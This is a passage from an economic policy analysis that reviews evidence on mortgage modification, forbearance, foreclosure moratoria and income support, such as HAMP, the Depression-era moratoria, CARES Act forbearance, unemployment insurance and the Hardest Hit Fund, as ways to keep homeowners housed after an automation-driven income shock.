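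Ganong and Noel estimated the cost per foreclosure avoided from the most favourable result that the data allowed, a drop of 3.6 percentage points in the share of borrowers who entered foreclosure. About half of the foreclosures that lenders start end in the loss of the home, so debt forgiveness saved at most 1.8 homes per 100 loans. The government had spent about $10,000 per loan, which works out to at least $556,000 per home saved ($10,000 ÷ 0.018). The Department of Housing and Urban Development had put the social cost of a foreclosure at $51,000. Since the best estimate of the effect was close to zero, the true cost per home saved was probably much higher.

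Ganong and Noel also tested whether cancelling debt raised spending, this time by comparing all the borrowers in the two versions before and after their modifications. An average of $67,000 in extra forgiveness raised monthly spending by less than $2 on credit cards and less than $10 on cars. That is about 0.3 cents a year for each dollar cancelled, whereas earlier studies found that an ordinary homeowner spends around nine cents more when the house gains a dollar in value. The difference probably arises because a borrower who still owes 115% of the home's value can't borrow against it or sell it at a profit. Ganong and Noel calculate that the typical recipient would have waited eight years before the forgiveness let them borrow more.

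The second experiment used HAMP's entry rule. Borrowers who already paid just under 31% of their income could not join, so Chase offered them its own modification, designed to cut the payment by 30%, mainly by extending the loan. About half of those just above 31% went into HAMP, which had to cut their payments only slightly to reach its target. As a result, payment cuts were 18 percentage points deeper just below 31% than just above it.

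Within two years, 31.6% of borrowers just above the cutoff fell 90 days behind, six percentage points more than those just below it. Each 1% off the payment reduced defaults by about 1%. Public Citizen's *Study Examines Impact of Mortgage Modification Programs* describes research that found a larger effect, with a 10% cut in the payment lowering default by 22%. The deeper cuts cost the lender almost nothing because borrowers made up the difference by paying for longer. After allowing for the defaults avoided, Ganong and Noel estimate that the lender gained about $5,000 per loan.

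They then asked how lenders could cut payments at the lowest cost. To lower the payment by 10% on a typical loan from this group, extending the term would leave the lender almost $20,000 better off, while a temporary rate cut would cost it about $14,000. Deferring principal, cutting the rate permanently and cancelling principal would each cost between $22,000 and $32,000. They calculate that if HAMP had started by extending the term instead of cutting the rate, the median borrower's payment cut would have cost lenders and taxpayers $63,000 less. The same money could have prevented another 240,000 defaults.

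Extending the term would do much less for the reference household. Lenders in that ranking gained from keeping old loans alive because the typical loan charged 6.7% when new mortgages charged about 4%. If new loans charge 6%, the same rate as the reference household's loan, its lender gains nothing by waiting. The household gains little too, because $2,000 of its first $2,398 payment is interest. Going from 30 to 40 years at 6% lowers the payment by only $197, to $2,201, or 59% of the household's income. The Flex Modification, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted after HAMP ended, also relies on a 40-year term, according to slides from the Philadelphia Fed.

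### How far the results reach

Both groups in the first experiment had their payments cut to 31% of income, so the experiment shows that cancelling debt adds little once the payment is affordable. It does not show what cancelling debt would do on its own. The borrowers also still owed more than their homes were worth. A write-down large enough to change that might work much better, because an owner could then sell the house instead of defaulting. Ganong and Noel considered this and concluded that it would have been extremely expensive. Borrowers whom servicers assessed for forgiveness owed on average about $100,000 more than their homes were worth, and cancelling all of that would have cost $5 million for each completed foreclosure it prevented.

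The data also have weaknesses. Some servicers ran the test once and reported the same number for both versions, which put many borrowers exactly on the line. On the advice of Treasury staff, Ganong and Noel dropped those records as errors. They could match only half of the HAMP records to credit files, though the matched borrowers looked like the rest. In the second experiment, the Chase borrowers also received less forgiveness and slightly deeper rate cuts than the HAMP borrowers, so the length of the loan was not the only difference. Loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave almost the same result, a fall of 6.1 points, but noticeably more of these borrowers were just above the line than just below it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

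The short follow-up is the bigger limit on applying the study to automation. It followed borrowers for about three years, and forgiveness would not lower their payments relative to the ordinary version until the sixth year. The published version of the study, Ganong and Noel (2020), limits its conclusion about why people default to "borrowers in our sample". It also cites evidence that the sixth-year increase was manageable, since raising the payment by about 10% lifted the default rate over the next year only from 3.8% to 4.6%. But the reference household's payment would rise by about 70%.

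Scharlemann and Shore (2015), in *The Effect of Negative Equity on Mortgage Default*, studied the same forgiveness and found a small benefit. They estimated that 3.1% of loans fell behind and left the programme each quarter, and that 3.8% would have done so without forgiveness. Over three years, that adds up to about six fewer failures per 100 loans. The average write-down was 28% of the balance, which would be $112,000 on the reference household's loan, so each default avoided would take nearly $2 million of cancelled debt. Lenders would never have collected some of that money, but the cost is still very high. The two studies are closer than they first appear. When Ganong and Noel scaled Scharlemann and Shore's estimate down to the size of write-down in their own experiment, it came to 1.9 points, which is within Ganong and Noel's margin of error.

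In *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress*, Dobbie and Song (2020) found the opposite pattern for credit cards. In their experiment with struggling card borrowers, write-downs improved people's finances and their results in the labour market, even though the relief took three to five years to arrive. Immediately lower payments had no positive effect. Ganong and Noel suggest that people may be more calculating about card debts because defaulting on them does not usually cost them their home. That may be right, but it makes it harder to apply the HAMP results to every kind of debt. Laid-off professionals will often have card debts as well as a mortgage, and the same relief may not suit both.

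### Who should take the loss?

Atif Mian and Amir Sufi made the best-known case for cancelling debt in their 2014 book *House of Debt*. When house prices fall, the owners who borrowed most bear the first losses and cut their spending hardest. The slump then spreads to shops and workers who never had a risky mortgage. If lenders took part of the loss, their wealthier investors would cut spending by less than the indebted owners do. In related work, Mian and his co-authors found that people in areas where the average mortgage was above 90% of the home's value changed their spending by 18 cents for each dollar their housing wealth changed, twice the figure for the median household.

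Ganong and Noel's evidence weakens this argument's claim about quick stimulus. Owners who are far underwater can't turn a little extra equity into cash the way owners near the 90% mark can. Their model implies that using HAMP's $4.6 billion in forgiveness subsidies for direct payments to borrowers would have raised spending by $1.4 billion, at least ten times as much as the forgiveness did.

The evidence offers much less guidance on who should bear a loss that has already happened. In Equitable Growth's *Reviewing Ryan Avent's Review* (2014), the economist Brad DeLong notes that governments had often made creditors absorb losses on unpayable debts, from the Depression to the emerging-market crises of the 1990s. He finds it puzzling that the United States did not do so for housing after 2009. In Equitable Growth's *Comment on Eberly and Krishnamurthy*, he adds that the excess debt disappeared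 anyway, mostly through foreclosures, a process he calls "brutal". His point matters most for households that can never repay, because lenders will lose money on those loans whether or not they cancel any debt. For these households, the useful comparison is between a write-down and a foreclosure.

Eberly and Krishnamurthy (2014), in *Efficient Credit Policies in a Housing Debt Crisis*, model a household whose income falls in a crisis and recovers afterwards, and which cannot borrow to get through. A dollar of public money does more good for this household during the crisis than later. Cancelling debt delivers that dollar slowly, because the borrower receives it in small amounts over the life of the loan. Eberly and Krishnamurthy conclude that governments should pay to lower payments and leave write-downs to lenders. Lenders have their own reason to offer write-downs, because forgiving part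 of the loan can be cheaper than foreclosing when a borrower is about to walk away from an underwater house.

Lenders rarely offer this relief early. A loan may recover without help, so the lender gains by waiting until just before default. Lenders also worry that an offer will attract borrowers who would have paid in full.

The case for giving relief early depends on income recovering. If income stays as low as it is now, the household will be no better able to pay later, and early relief has no particular advantage. Equitable Growth's *How not to help distressed mortgage borrowers* raised a milder version of this concern about borrowers with extended loans, some of whom could be making mortgage payments for the rest of their lives. A 45-year-old who took out a new 40-year mortgage on half their old salary would be paying it until 85.

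### Slow servicers and opportunistic borrowers

Better terms help only if somebody processes the application. Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Intervention in Debt Renegotiation*, found that HAMP reached a third of the indebted households it was meant for. They measured its effect by comparing owner-occupiers with landlords, who at first could not apply. Each HAMP modification raised the total number of modifications by about 0.84, so most of them did not replace help that lenders would have given anyway. By the end of 2012 the programme would have produced about a million extra modifications and prevented roughly 600,000 foreclosures, while the government had hoped to help three to four million homeowners.

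Money was probably not the main obstacle. Servicers received $1,000 for each completed modification and up to $1,000 a year for three more years, compared with a normal fee of $400 to $1,000 a year on a $200,000 loan. But a few large servicers modified loans at half the rate of the others, and differences between their borrowers were too small to explain the gap. These firms had also renegotiated less before HAMP began, and had fewer or busier staff, less training and weaker call centres. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that HAMP would have produced about 70% more permanent modifications if these firms had matched the others.

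All the servicers in the main data belonged to large banks. The non-bank firms that now service most agency loans would receive many applications at once, just as missed payments reduced their cash. A government that expects a shock would do well to check these firms' staffing beforehand, since subsidies did little to improve staffing afterwards.

Checking each applicant is slow, too. Borrowers had to make reduced payments for a trial period and supply documents before the change became permanent, and only about 53% of trials reached that stage. A simpler rule would be quicker but would tempt people to stop paying in order to qualify.

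In 2008, to settle lawsuits over deceptive lending, the large mortgage lender Countrywide promised new terms to subprime borrowers, those with weak credit, who were at least 60 days behind. Many did not have to prove their income. The settlement became public in October, two months before the offers began. Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior*, compared Countrywide's borrowers with similar borrowers whose loans other firms serviced. After the announcement, Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by 0.54 percentage points more than the others', a relative increase of a tenth. The increase was largest among borrowers who were otherwise least likely to default.

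In their 2011 draft, Mayer and colleagues found that the extra defaulters kept up with their other debts, which people who have run out of money usually don't do. Defaults rose by more than 20% among borrowers with plenty of unused credit on their cards. Prime borrowers often have unused credit too, so a rule that requires only two missed payments could be expensive in an AI shock. HAMP's income checks seem to have worked better, since Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of widespread deliberate default.

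Income checks cannot show whether a loss is permanent, and they can discourage people from earning more. If the reference household's main earner found a $60,000 job before applying, the 31% payment target would be $387 a month higher than on $45,000. HAMP set the payment once, so later raises did not increase it. A programme that adjusted payments to income for decades would have to keep checking incomes, and part of any raise would go to a higher payment.

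### What would keep the reference household in its home?

Suppose now that the salary never returns. The household pays $1,162 a month for 40 years and never misses a payment. At a 6% discount rate, those payments are worth

$1,162.50 × (1 − 1.005⁻⁴⁸⁰) ÷ 0.005 ≈ $211,000.

The $16,000 of deferred principal adds only about $1,500 to the loan's present value, because it arrives after 40 years. Foreclosure brings the lender $300,000, about $89,000 more than the modified loan, even if the household is certain to pay. To match foreclosure, the lender would need $1,651 a month, or 44% of the household's income. The loan would fail a HAMP test with these numbers.

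The government could close the gap with a single payment of $89,000 or with $488 a month for 40 years. The monthly subsidy looks better for taxpayers, because it can stop if the family moves or recovers. HAMP's subsidies were much smaller than either amount. Taxpayers spent about $27 billion on 1.7 million modifications, or about $16,000 each. If the 31% also had to cover property tax, the lender would receive only $537 a month, and the subsidy would have to be around $200,000.

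The gap depends heavily on the discount rate. The modified loan would be worth about $300,000 at 3.5%, enough for the lender to break even with no subsidy, but $187,000 at 7%. SIGTARP's *The Net Present Value Test's Impact on the Home Affordable Modification Program* (2012), an audit by the watchdog for the bailout funds, found that letting servicers add a risk premium to the rate reduced the number of homeowners who got help.

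House prices matter just as much. The next table keeps the 6% rate and the assumption that a quarter of the price goes to costs.

| Fall in price from $500,000 | Foreclosure returns | Subsidy the lender would need |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $300,000 | $89,000 |
| 30% | $262,500 | $51,000 |
| 40% | $225,000 | $14,000 |
| 50% | $187,500 | None; modifying gains it $24,000 |

The lender would modify the loan without a subsidy once prices had fallen by about 44%. In 2011, after the housing crash, Fannie Mae lost 56% of the balance on the homes it foreclosed on or let go for less than the debt, according to figures that Ganong and Noel cite. A loss of that size on the reference household's loan would leave the lender with $176,000, so it would do much better by modifying the loan. In a milder slump, lenders would prefer to foreclose. Policies that prop up house prices would therefore make lenders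 more inclined to foreclose on people who can't recover, and raise the subsidy needed to stop them. Lenders would also have a reason to foreclose early if they expected prices to keep falling, as in the continuing shock.

If a foreclosure has a social cost of $51,000, as the housing department estimated in 2010, the subsidy would be worth paying only after house prices had fallen by about 30%. The estimate would be higher in today's money, so a somewhat smaller fall would be enough.

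Selling the home is also a cheaper option, but only while there are buyers. A sale at $400,000 would bring in $376,000 after selling costs. A lender that accepted this and cancelled the remaining $24,000 would end up $76,000 better off than after a foreclosure. The family would still have to leave, but it would owe nothing, and taxpayers would pay nothing.

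## When is it enough to pause payments and foreclosures?

Pausing payments and foreclosures is enough if the borrower's income recovers and someone can cover the lender's missing cash until then. If the income doesn't recover, the debt grows for as long as the pause lasts. A pause can start within weeks, while changing a loan's terms takes months, and in that time nobody can tell whether a laid-off accountant will be back on the old salary next year.

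Governments can pause either the payments or the foreclosures. In forbearance, the lender accepts smaller payments, or none, for a fixed time, either by choice or because the law requires it. Interest builds up and the missed sums remain due, but the lender does not treat the borrower as in default. A foreclosure moratorium delays the seizure of the home but leaves the payments due. A borrower protected only by a moratorium still defaults by missing payments, and may face late fees and a damaged credit record.

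### Who covers the missing payments

When the reference household pauses payments, someone else has to cover the missing $2,398 a month. If a bank kept the loan, it waits for the money and can usually borrow from the central bank in the meantime. If the loan is in an agency security, the servicer has to advance the money to investors. In April 2020 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac limited this duty to four months of principal and interest, about $9,600 on the reference household's loan, after which the two companies took over the advances. Ginnie Mae offered emergency loans to its own servicers.

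A servicer that is short of cash has a reason to discourage pauses, even when the law entitles borrowers to them. The CARES Act, the American relief law of March 2020, gave every borrower with a federally backed mortgage the same right to pause payments, known as forbearance. Piskorski, Cherry and colleagues found in *Shadow Bank Distress and Household Debt Relief* that non-bank lenders granted forbearance to similar borrowers at a 27% lower rate than banks did. Non-banks with more capital granted it much more often. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) also found that servicers significantly influenced who got relief. Since non-banks now handle more than two-thirds of agency servicing, a government should arrange credit for them when it orders a pause.

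### The moratoria of the 1930s

In 1933 American lenders foreclosed on about 1,000 homes a day, and by the start of 1934 as many as half of urban home mortgages were delinquent. Loan terms made this worse, because many mortgages ran for only a few years and required little or no repayment of principal until the end, when the owner expected to refinance. Once banks were failing and prices had collapsed, owners who could still pay the interest could lose their homes because they could not refinance. Iowa passed the first moratorium in February 1933, and Coughlin and Wheelock (2008), in *Government Response to Mortgage Distress*, count 27 states that limited or halted foreclosures over the next 18 months.

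Most of these laws covered only some borrowers. New York, for example, protected owners who had fallen behind on principal but kept paying interest and taxes. This greatly helped owners whose whole loan had come due, but it would do little for the reference household, whose early payments are mostly interest.

Other states left the decision to judges, who tried to separate illiquid borrowers from insolvent ones. *The Economic Consequences of Foreclosure Suspensions in the Great Depression* (Drall and Rawcliffe, 2026) describes two farmers who had lost their land at foreclosure sales in 1934 and wanted more time to buy it back. L.E. Julius of Iowa still had livestock and machinery, and a federal lender had promised him $7,500 in refinancing. The court gave him more time. Mary Bukowski, a widow in Minnesota, had paid nothing for five years, owed more than $1,300 in taxes and had not looked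 for refinancing. The state's supreme court refused her request. Judges usually required some payment during the delay, so people with very little income got no protection.

The US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and courts had struck down earlier moratoria on that ground. Minnesota's 1933 law let judges extend the period in which owners could buy back a foreclosed home, until May 1935 at the latest. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). The Blaisdells could stay in their home if they paid $40 a month, which went first to taxes and upkeep and then to the lender. The Court relied on the emergency, the law's public purpose, and the fact that the relief was short, conditional and supervised by judges, who made sure the lender received something.

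Later rulings set limits. In 1935 the Court struck down an Arkansas scheme that let debtors keep their property for years without paying interest, taxes or rent. That year it also struck down a federal act that let bankrupt farmers reduce their debts to the current value of their land, though it later upheld a narrower version. Nebraska's highest court ruled in 1938 that a continuing depression no longer justified that state's moratorium. On these precedents, an American state could probably defend a two-year pause at the start of an AI shock. It would struggle to defend renewing the pause for a decade, because the Court upheld the moratorium in *Blaisdell* as a response to a temporary emergency.

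The moratoria reduced farm foreclosures in the short run, according to research reviewed by Coughlin and Wheelock, who know of no study of the effect on home foreclosures. Private lenders then made significantly fewer farm loans in the states with moratoria and tended to charge more for them. Local banks and individuals cut back more than insurance companies, which had lower funding costs and safer borrowers.

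Drall and Rawcliffe found that, over the longer term, the state moratoria of the 1930s preserved at least 250,000 farms and raised local borrowing costs by roughly 10%. They compared counties with many and few mortgaged farms, in states with and without moratoria, before and after the laws, and checked the results on 476 neighbouring counties along state borders. A similar increase today would raise a 6% mortgage rate to 6.6%, adding about $156 to the monthly payment on a new $400,000 loan. The states in the 1930s did not compensate lenders, so a programme backed by federal guarantees would probably raise rates by less.

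The protected farmers and their children were also less likely to move into manufacturing, even two decades later. The parallel is loose because a house, unlike a farm, is not a workplace, but help that depends on keeping a particular house could hold a laid-off programmer in a city where the jobs have disappeared. Drall and Rawcliffe point out that policymakers in the 1930s could not have known how well manufacturing would do after the war. Governments facing automation would find it just as hard to predict where the next good jobs will be.

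The state moratoria kept families on the land until other help arrived, but did not save the farms alone. Crop prices recovered, the federal government paid farmers to plant less, and federal lenders refinanced their debts on a huge scale. By 1935 farm income was more than 50% higher than in 1932.

### The pandemic pause

The CARES Act automatically paused payments only on federal student loans. Mortgage borrowers had to ask their servicer for a pause, but they needed only to state that the pandemic had caused them hardship, without providing documents. They could postpone payments for up to 18 months without penalty, according to Brookings' *Lessons learned from housing policy during COVID-19*.

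*Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed, using credit records for more than 20 million people. Between March 2020 and May 2021, about 72 million Americans entered forbearance on loans worth $2.3 trillion and skipped $86 billion of payments. Mortgages made up $1.4 trillion of the loans and $31 billion of the skipped payments. If everyone in the temporary shock paused payments for two years, and their loans resembled the reference household's, they would defer about $96 billion, three times the mortgage payments skipped in that period.

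More than 90% of the mortgage borrowers who qualified never asked for a pause, and about a quarter of those who got one kept paying in full. Borrowers had to repay whatever they skipped, so people who didn't need help had little reason to take it. That makes a pause much cheaper to offer widely than a write-down, which even people who didn't need help would want. Borrowers with low credit scores were more than four times as likely to use a pause as those with excellent scores. But people with above-median incomes accounted for 72% of the skipped mortgage payments, because their loans were larger. Many of them earned too much to qualify for the government's stimulus cheques, and laid-off professionals could also be excluded from aid that depended on last year's income.

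Cherry and colleagues used the relationship between unemployment, house prices and default from 2006 to 2017 to predict mortgage delinquency. Their model predicted a peak of 6.85% in April 2020, but the actual rate stayed below 2% from May. The gap overstates how much forbearance helped, because credit bureaus do not record a paused loan as overdue. The Mortgage Bankers Association does count paused loans as delinquent, and its figures for loans at least 90 days late rose sharply in 2020, as McBride notes.

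A better test is what happened when the pauses ended. By May 2021 about three-quarters of the mortgage borrowers had left forbearance, and Cherry and colleagues had data on how 2.6 million of them left. Some borrowers appear in more than one row of the table.

| How the borrower left | Share of those who left | Average months in forbearance |
|---|---|---|
| Owed nothing | 37% | 4.3 |
| Repaid the missed sums within two months | 15% | 4.7 |
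| Paid off or refinanced the loan | 4% | 4.1 |
| Went on with higher monthly payments | 45% | 5.4 |
| Added to the loan balance | 24% | 6.3 |
| Had the loan modified | 7% | 6.0 |

Over half of borrowers left their payment pauses with no arrears or cleared them almost at once. Those with longer pauses more often ended up with a larger debt or a modified loan. About 1.1 million borrowers were still skipping payments in May 2021, and Cherry and colleagues expected that those still doing so in September would owe about $14,200 each, or 3.4 months of income. Few could have paid that in one payment, but adding a year of missed payments to the loan would raise a typical monthly bill by only $90 to $120.

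Britain did much the same without a new statute. From March 2020, following guidance from the financial regulator, lenders offered mortgage "payment holidays" of three months, later extended to six, while interest continued to build up. By June, payments on about one mortgage in six were paused. Most borrowers then resumed full payments, and serious arrears stayed at around 1% of home loans after the scheme closed in July 2021.

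In both countries the lost incomes mostly came back, and governments supported households with cash in the meantime. House prices also rose, so owners who could not resume their payments could usually sell for more than they owed. *Lessons Learned from Mortgage Borrower Policies and Outcomes during the COVID-19 Pandemic* credits part of the American programme's success to rising prices and warns that prices may not rise in future downturns. If an AI shock lowered both incomes and house prices in the same cities, owners who could not resume their payments would no longer be able to clear their mortgages by selling.

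### What American borrowers can get now

The pandemic rules have ended. Under Fannie Mae's *Forbearance Plan*, a servicer can pause payments for up to three months at a time and 12 months in total, and needs permission to go beyond that. Without that permission, the reference household could defer about $28,800, half of the two-year figure.

Fannie Mae lets borrowers spread the missed payments over up to 12 months on top of the normal payment, or resume the normal payment and leave the arrears until later. Repaying a one-year pause over the next year would double the household's bill to $4,796 a month. That is 32% of its old income but more than its entire new income, so only a borrower who had found another well-paid job could afford it.

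The Federal Housing Administration ended its pandemic-era relief options on September 30, 2025, arguing that they had raised the risk to its insurance fund, set many borrowers up for failure and let others abuse the process (FHA, 2025). It now allows a borrower only one permanent change, such as a loan modification, every 24 months. That limit could cause trouble in a continuing shock, where a family might lose one salary this year and the other next year.

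Borrowers still need little paperwork. *Mortgagee Letter 2025-21* (2025), from HUD, the housing department that oversees FHA, does not require them to document unemployment or a fall in pay. But they must make three months of trial payments, or four if they have not yet defaulted, before a permanent change takes effect. FHA can also move arrears into a second, interest-free loan that is due when the owner sells the home or pays off the mortgage. This second loan is capped at 30% of the unpaid balance. On a $400,000 loan the limit would be $120,000, enough for about 50 missed payments of $2,398, excluding taxes and insurance. That would cover a two-year pause, provided the family could then afford its mortgage.

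HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2026-08* (2026), binding since September 21, 2026, makes it harder to delay foreclosure by applying repeatedly. A borrower who declines a trial plan for the third time in one default now counts as having failed it. The lender can begin foreclosure once three payments are overdue and it has reviewed and rejected a full application. It must consider a new application only if the borrower's circumstances have changed in a way that affects eligibility.

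The share of FHA loans in foreclosure reached 1.89% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since early 2017. The Mortgage Bankers Association, in a statement that McBride reproduces, lists the end of the pandemic-era rules as one possible reason for borrowers' difficulties, along with slow wage growth and rising debts elsewhere. Some of these borrowers might have lost their homes earlier if the relief had been less generous, but one quarter's figures can't show how many.

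### What two more years are worth

A full two-year pause is enough for the reference household if its salary returns. The pause defers about $57,600 and leaves the household owing about $448,000. The lender can spread that debt over the remaining 28 years, which raises the payment from $2,398 to about $2,756, or 18% of income. The lender's only loss is the delay in repayment.

If the salary doesn't return, $2,756 is 73% of the household's income, and the family has to sell or default after all. At the start, a sale at $425,000 would have cleared its debt. Now it needs about $477,000, so a 5% fall in price is enough to leave a shortfall. If the house sold for the original $500,000, the family would keep $22,000 from the sale instead of $70,000. Living there for those two years cost about as much in interest, tax and upkeep as renting a similar house, but a family on $45,000 a year needs somewhere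 cheaper.

The lender's decision is harder, because at the start it doesn't know which case it faces. Take the earlier example in which prices have fallen by 20% and foreclosure returns $300,000. At a 6% discount rate, the same $300,000 received two years later is worth about $266,000 today, while a loan that resumes in full is worth about $397,000. If p is the chance that the salary returns, a pause beats immediate foreclosure when

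p × $397,000 + (1 − p) × $266,000 > $300,000,

which means when p is above about 26%. If the lender expects prices to fall by another 10% during the pause, the threshold rises to 38%. A lender could reasonably wait on most borrowers in the temporary shock and on very few in the permanent one.

Shorter pauses reduce the loss from misjudging whether a borrower will recover. Each three-month step costs about $4,500 because it delays the foreclosure money, and at each step the servicer can check the borrower's current income. Governments can use the same months to hire staff, set income limits and pass laws for the borrowers who won't recover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Analysis of a Mortgage Foreclosure Moratorium*, a moratorium gives everyone more time to judge prices and weigh the alternatives, but it can also delay the sales that the housing market needs to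 stabilise.

If most laid-off accountants in a city have found new work that pays $45,000 after a year, there is little left to learn by waiting. Each further year of the pause adds about $24,000 to the reference household's debt.

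## Can the state replace lost income more cheaply than it can repair loans?

Replacing lost income is usually cheaper for the first few years. Bringing the reference household's mortgage payment down to 31% of its new income costs about $1,236 a month, or $14,800 a year, and the government can pay this without the lender agreeing to new terms. If people default mainly because they run out of cash, the payments should prevent default, and the lender does not need a rescue because it still receives its full $2,398 a month. But the total cost grows every year that the household's income stays below its old level. If income never recovers, the total eventually exceeds the cost of permanently modifying the loan.

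### Unemployment benefits as mortgage protection

The best-known evidence comes from unemployment insurance rather than housing policy. Each American state sets its own benefits, typically around half the old wage up to a cap that varies widely between states. In 2011 the most a laid-off worker could collect in regular benefits was about $6,000 in Mississippi and $28,000 in Massachusetts. For the reference household, the Mississippi maximum would cover two and a half mortgage payments and the Massachusetts maximum nearly twelve.

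Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2018), in *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer*, used these differences to estimate how many defaults the benefits prevented. An earlier draft, *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance* (2014), used about 65,000 households with mortgages from a Census Bureau survey to test whether missed payments fell among laid-off owners when their state raised its maximum benefit. Owners who kept their jobs served as a comparison, since higher benefits should not affect them, and the data showed no effect. Each extra $1,000 of maximum benefit lowered the share of laid-off owners behind on the mortgage by about a quarter of a percentage point. A layoff raised that share by about 6.5 points, so a $3,600 increase offset roughly 13% of that rise.

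The second comparison used the Great Recession, when Congress paid for extra weeks of unemployment benefits. By May 2009 the extensions ranged from 20 to 53 weeks, depending on the state. After controlling for local unemployment, each $1,000 of extra benefits lowered delinquency among the laid-off by 0.31 percentage points. The benefits also reduced delinquency among owners who owed at least 120% of their home's value, which fits the evidence that most underwater borrowers default because they run short of cash. Each extra $1,000 lowered delinquency by 0.66 points among households with $500 or less in savings, and by 0.11 points among those with more.

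Hsu and colleagues scaled these estimates up to a national total by multiplying the effect per $1,000 by the average size of the extensions and the share of households with a layoff. For 2009 this gave a 14% fall in delinquency. They found that loans already in arrears were about as likely to reach foreclosure whether benefits were high or low, so they assumed that foreclosures also fell by 14%, or 332,000 that year. They estimated that the extensions prevented about 1.4 million foreclosures from 2008 to 2012, which the published version revised to "more than 1.3 million". According to the American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018), that is two-thirds more than HAMP and the government's main refinancing scheme prevented together.

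The benefits also cost far more than those schemes. The federal government spent $250 billion on them, or about $179,000 for each of the 1.4 million foreclosures. HAMP spent about $27 billion, and if it prevented the 600,000 foreclosures that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it cost the government at most $45,000 for each one. Unemployment insurance therefore cost roughly four times as much per foreclosure prevented. But most of the money went to people who would not have lost their homes, and it paid for their food and rent, which HAMP did not. A fairer comparison would account for how much of the cost came back through the housing market.

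Hsu and colleagues estimated that the extensions spared Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the federal insurers $46 billion in losses, which cut the net cost to the government by about a fifth. Private mortgage investors avoided another $84 billion, equal to more than 30% of the capital that the Treasury put into banks during the crisis. This supports the idea that paying households can partly replace rescuing lenders, although the lenders contributed nothing in return.

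### How solid is the 1.3 million?

Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, found a problem with the comparison between states. Many states (32 in 2003, counting Washington, D.C.) tie their maximum benefit by law to the average local wage, so benefits rise when the local economy is doing well. Laid-off owners also have an easier time in a strong economy, whatever their benefits are. When Kessler allowed for this, the estimated effect of regular benefits shrank by about 64% and that of the extensions by 42%, and neither was still statistically distinguishable from zero.

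The 1.3 million estimate depends on the extensions. Scaling the draft's 1.4 million down by 42% leaves about 800,000 foreclosures prevented, at more than $300,000 each, and even then the margin of error includes zero. Hsu and colleagues also compared laid-off owners in the same state and year whose past wages entitled them to different benefits, and still found an effect. Kessler's objection doesn't apply to that result because it concerns differences between states. People with higher past wages may differ in other ways, which the controls may not fully capture. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

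Melzer himself told the American Economic Association that the effect would probably be smaller in a milder downturn. Unemployment insurance also fits the reference household badly, because benefits are capped at a small fraction of a $180,000 salary and normally stop when the earner takes the $45,000 job, which is when the permanent shortfall begins. Benefits would protect many borrowers in the temporary shock, but in the permanent shock they would mostly delay arrears by a few months.

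### Paying the mortgage directly

A government can also send the money straight to the mortgage servicer, so that it reaches only people with a mortgage they can't pay. The United States has tried this twice on a large scale.

The Treasury set up the Hardest Hit Fund in 2010 to give money to 18 states and the District of Columbia, whose housing agencies designed the help. The fund eventually grew to $9.6 billion. Some states planned to reduce principal, but the lenders would not take part. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that in California only one of the large servicing banks agreed, and that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac refused because they feared borrowers would default on purpose to have their debts cut. The state switched to covering payments for unemployed homeowners and clearing their arrears. According to the U.S. Treasury, about 80% of approved homeowners across the fund had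 lost a job or were earning less.

The best evidence on results comes from metropolitan areas that straddle a state line, with the fund available on one side only. *Does Temporary Mortgage Assistance for Unemployed Homeowners Reduce Longer-Term Mortgage Default?* (Moulton, Chun and colleagues, 2022) compared similar distressed borrowers on either side and, as a check, also used differences in how readily lenders took part. Help from the fund cut the chance of default and foreclosure over the next four years by about 40%, or about 26 percentage points. This implies that roughly 63% of unassisted borrowers defaulted, compared with 37% of those who got help.

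That is a very large effect for temporary help, and it lasted well after the payments ended. The fund paid the whole mortgage for up to 18 months, which would cost about $43,000 for the reference household. The $9.6 billion works out to about $23,000 for each of the 418,000 homeowners counted in NCSHA's *Hardest Hit Foreclosure Initiative*, or $88,000 per default avoided if they all benefited as much as the borrowers in the study. This rough figure is inflated by money spent on demolishing derelict houses. But it also overestimates the benefit to many homeowners, because the study's borrowers had all been at least two months behind and people in less trouble would have gained less, so the cost per default avoided could be higher.

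An earlier poster of the same title, by Moulton, Chun and colleagues, also reported results for the roughly one in ten recipients whose loan balance fell. After four years, the default rate was 40 percentage points lower for these recipients than for the comparison group, and 27 points lower for the other recipients. This seems to conflict with the HAMP finding that forgiveness added almost nothing. But state agencies chose who got the larger package, so the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of recipients.

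The fund had much more trouble reaching people than helping them. Five years after launch it had assisted 248,620 homeowners, according to the U.S. Treasury. By then unemployment had fallen to 5%. *Stabilizing Vulnerable Homeowners in a Time of Crisis* (Moulton, Drost and colleagues, 2026) cites an inspector general's audit that found a median wait of six months between applying and receiving help. Ohio later simplified its forms, which raised the share of applicants who received help by 23% and cut foreclosures among everyone who applied by 7.5%. According to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, the Treasury could not judge the fund as a whole because states reported their results in different ways.

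Pandemic aid to homeowners was also slow. Congress created the $10 billion Homeowner Assistance Fund in March 2021, a year after the lockdowns began, and most states started paying only in early 2022. By then most borrowers had already left forbearance. By March 2025 the fund had given $7.8 billion to 572,791 homeowners and spent almost $1 billion more on administration. The average state paid about $15,000 per household, mostly to clear arrears, and 91% of recipients earned less than the median income for their area.

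Moulton and colleagues followed the Ohio recipients through credit and wage records and found that more than 80% were paying on time at the end of 2023. The researchers say they can't separate the fund's effect from everything else that helped, and the recipients' pay had also recovered by then. Among homeowners who had used a payment pause before turning to the fund, about 13% were at least two months behind at the end of 2023, twice the rate of those who had used only one kind of help. An automation shock would produce large numbers of borrowers like these, whose trouble outlasts a pause.

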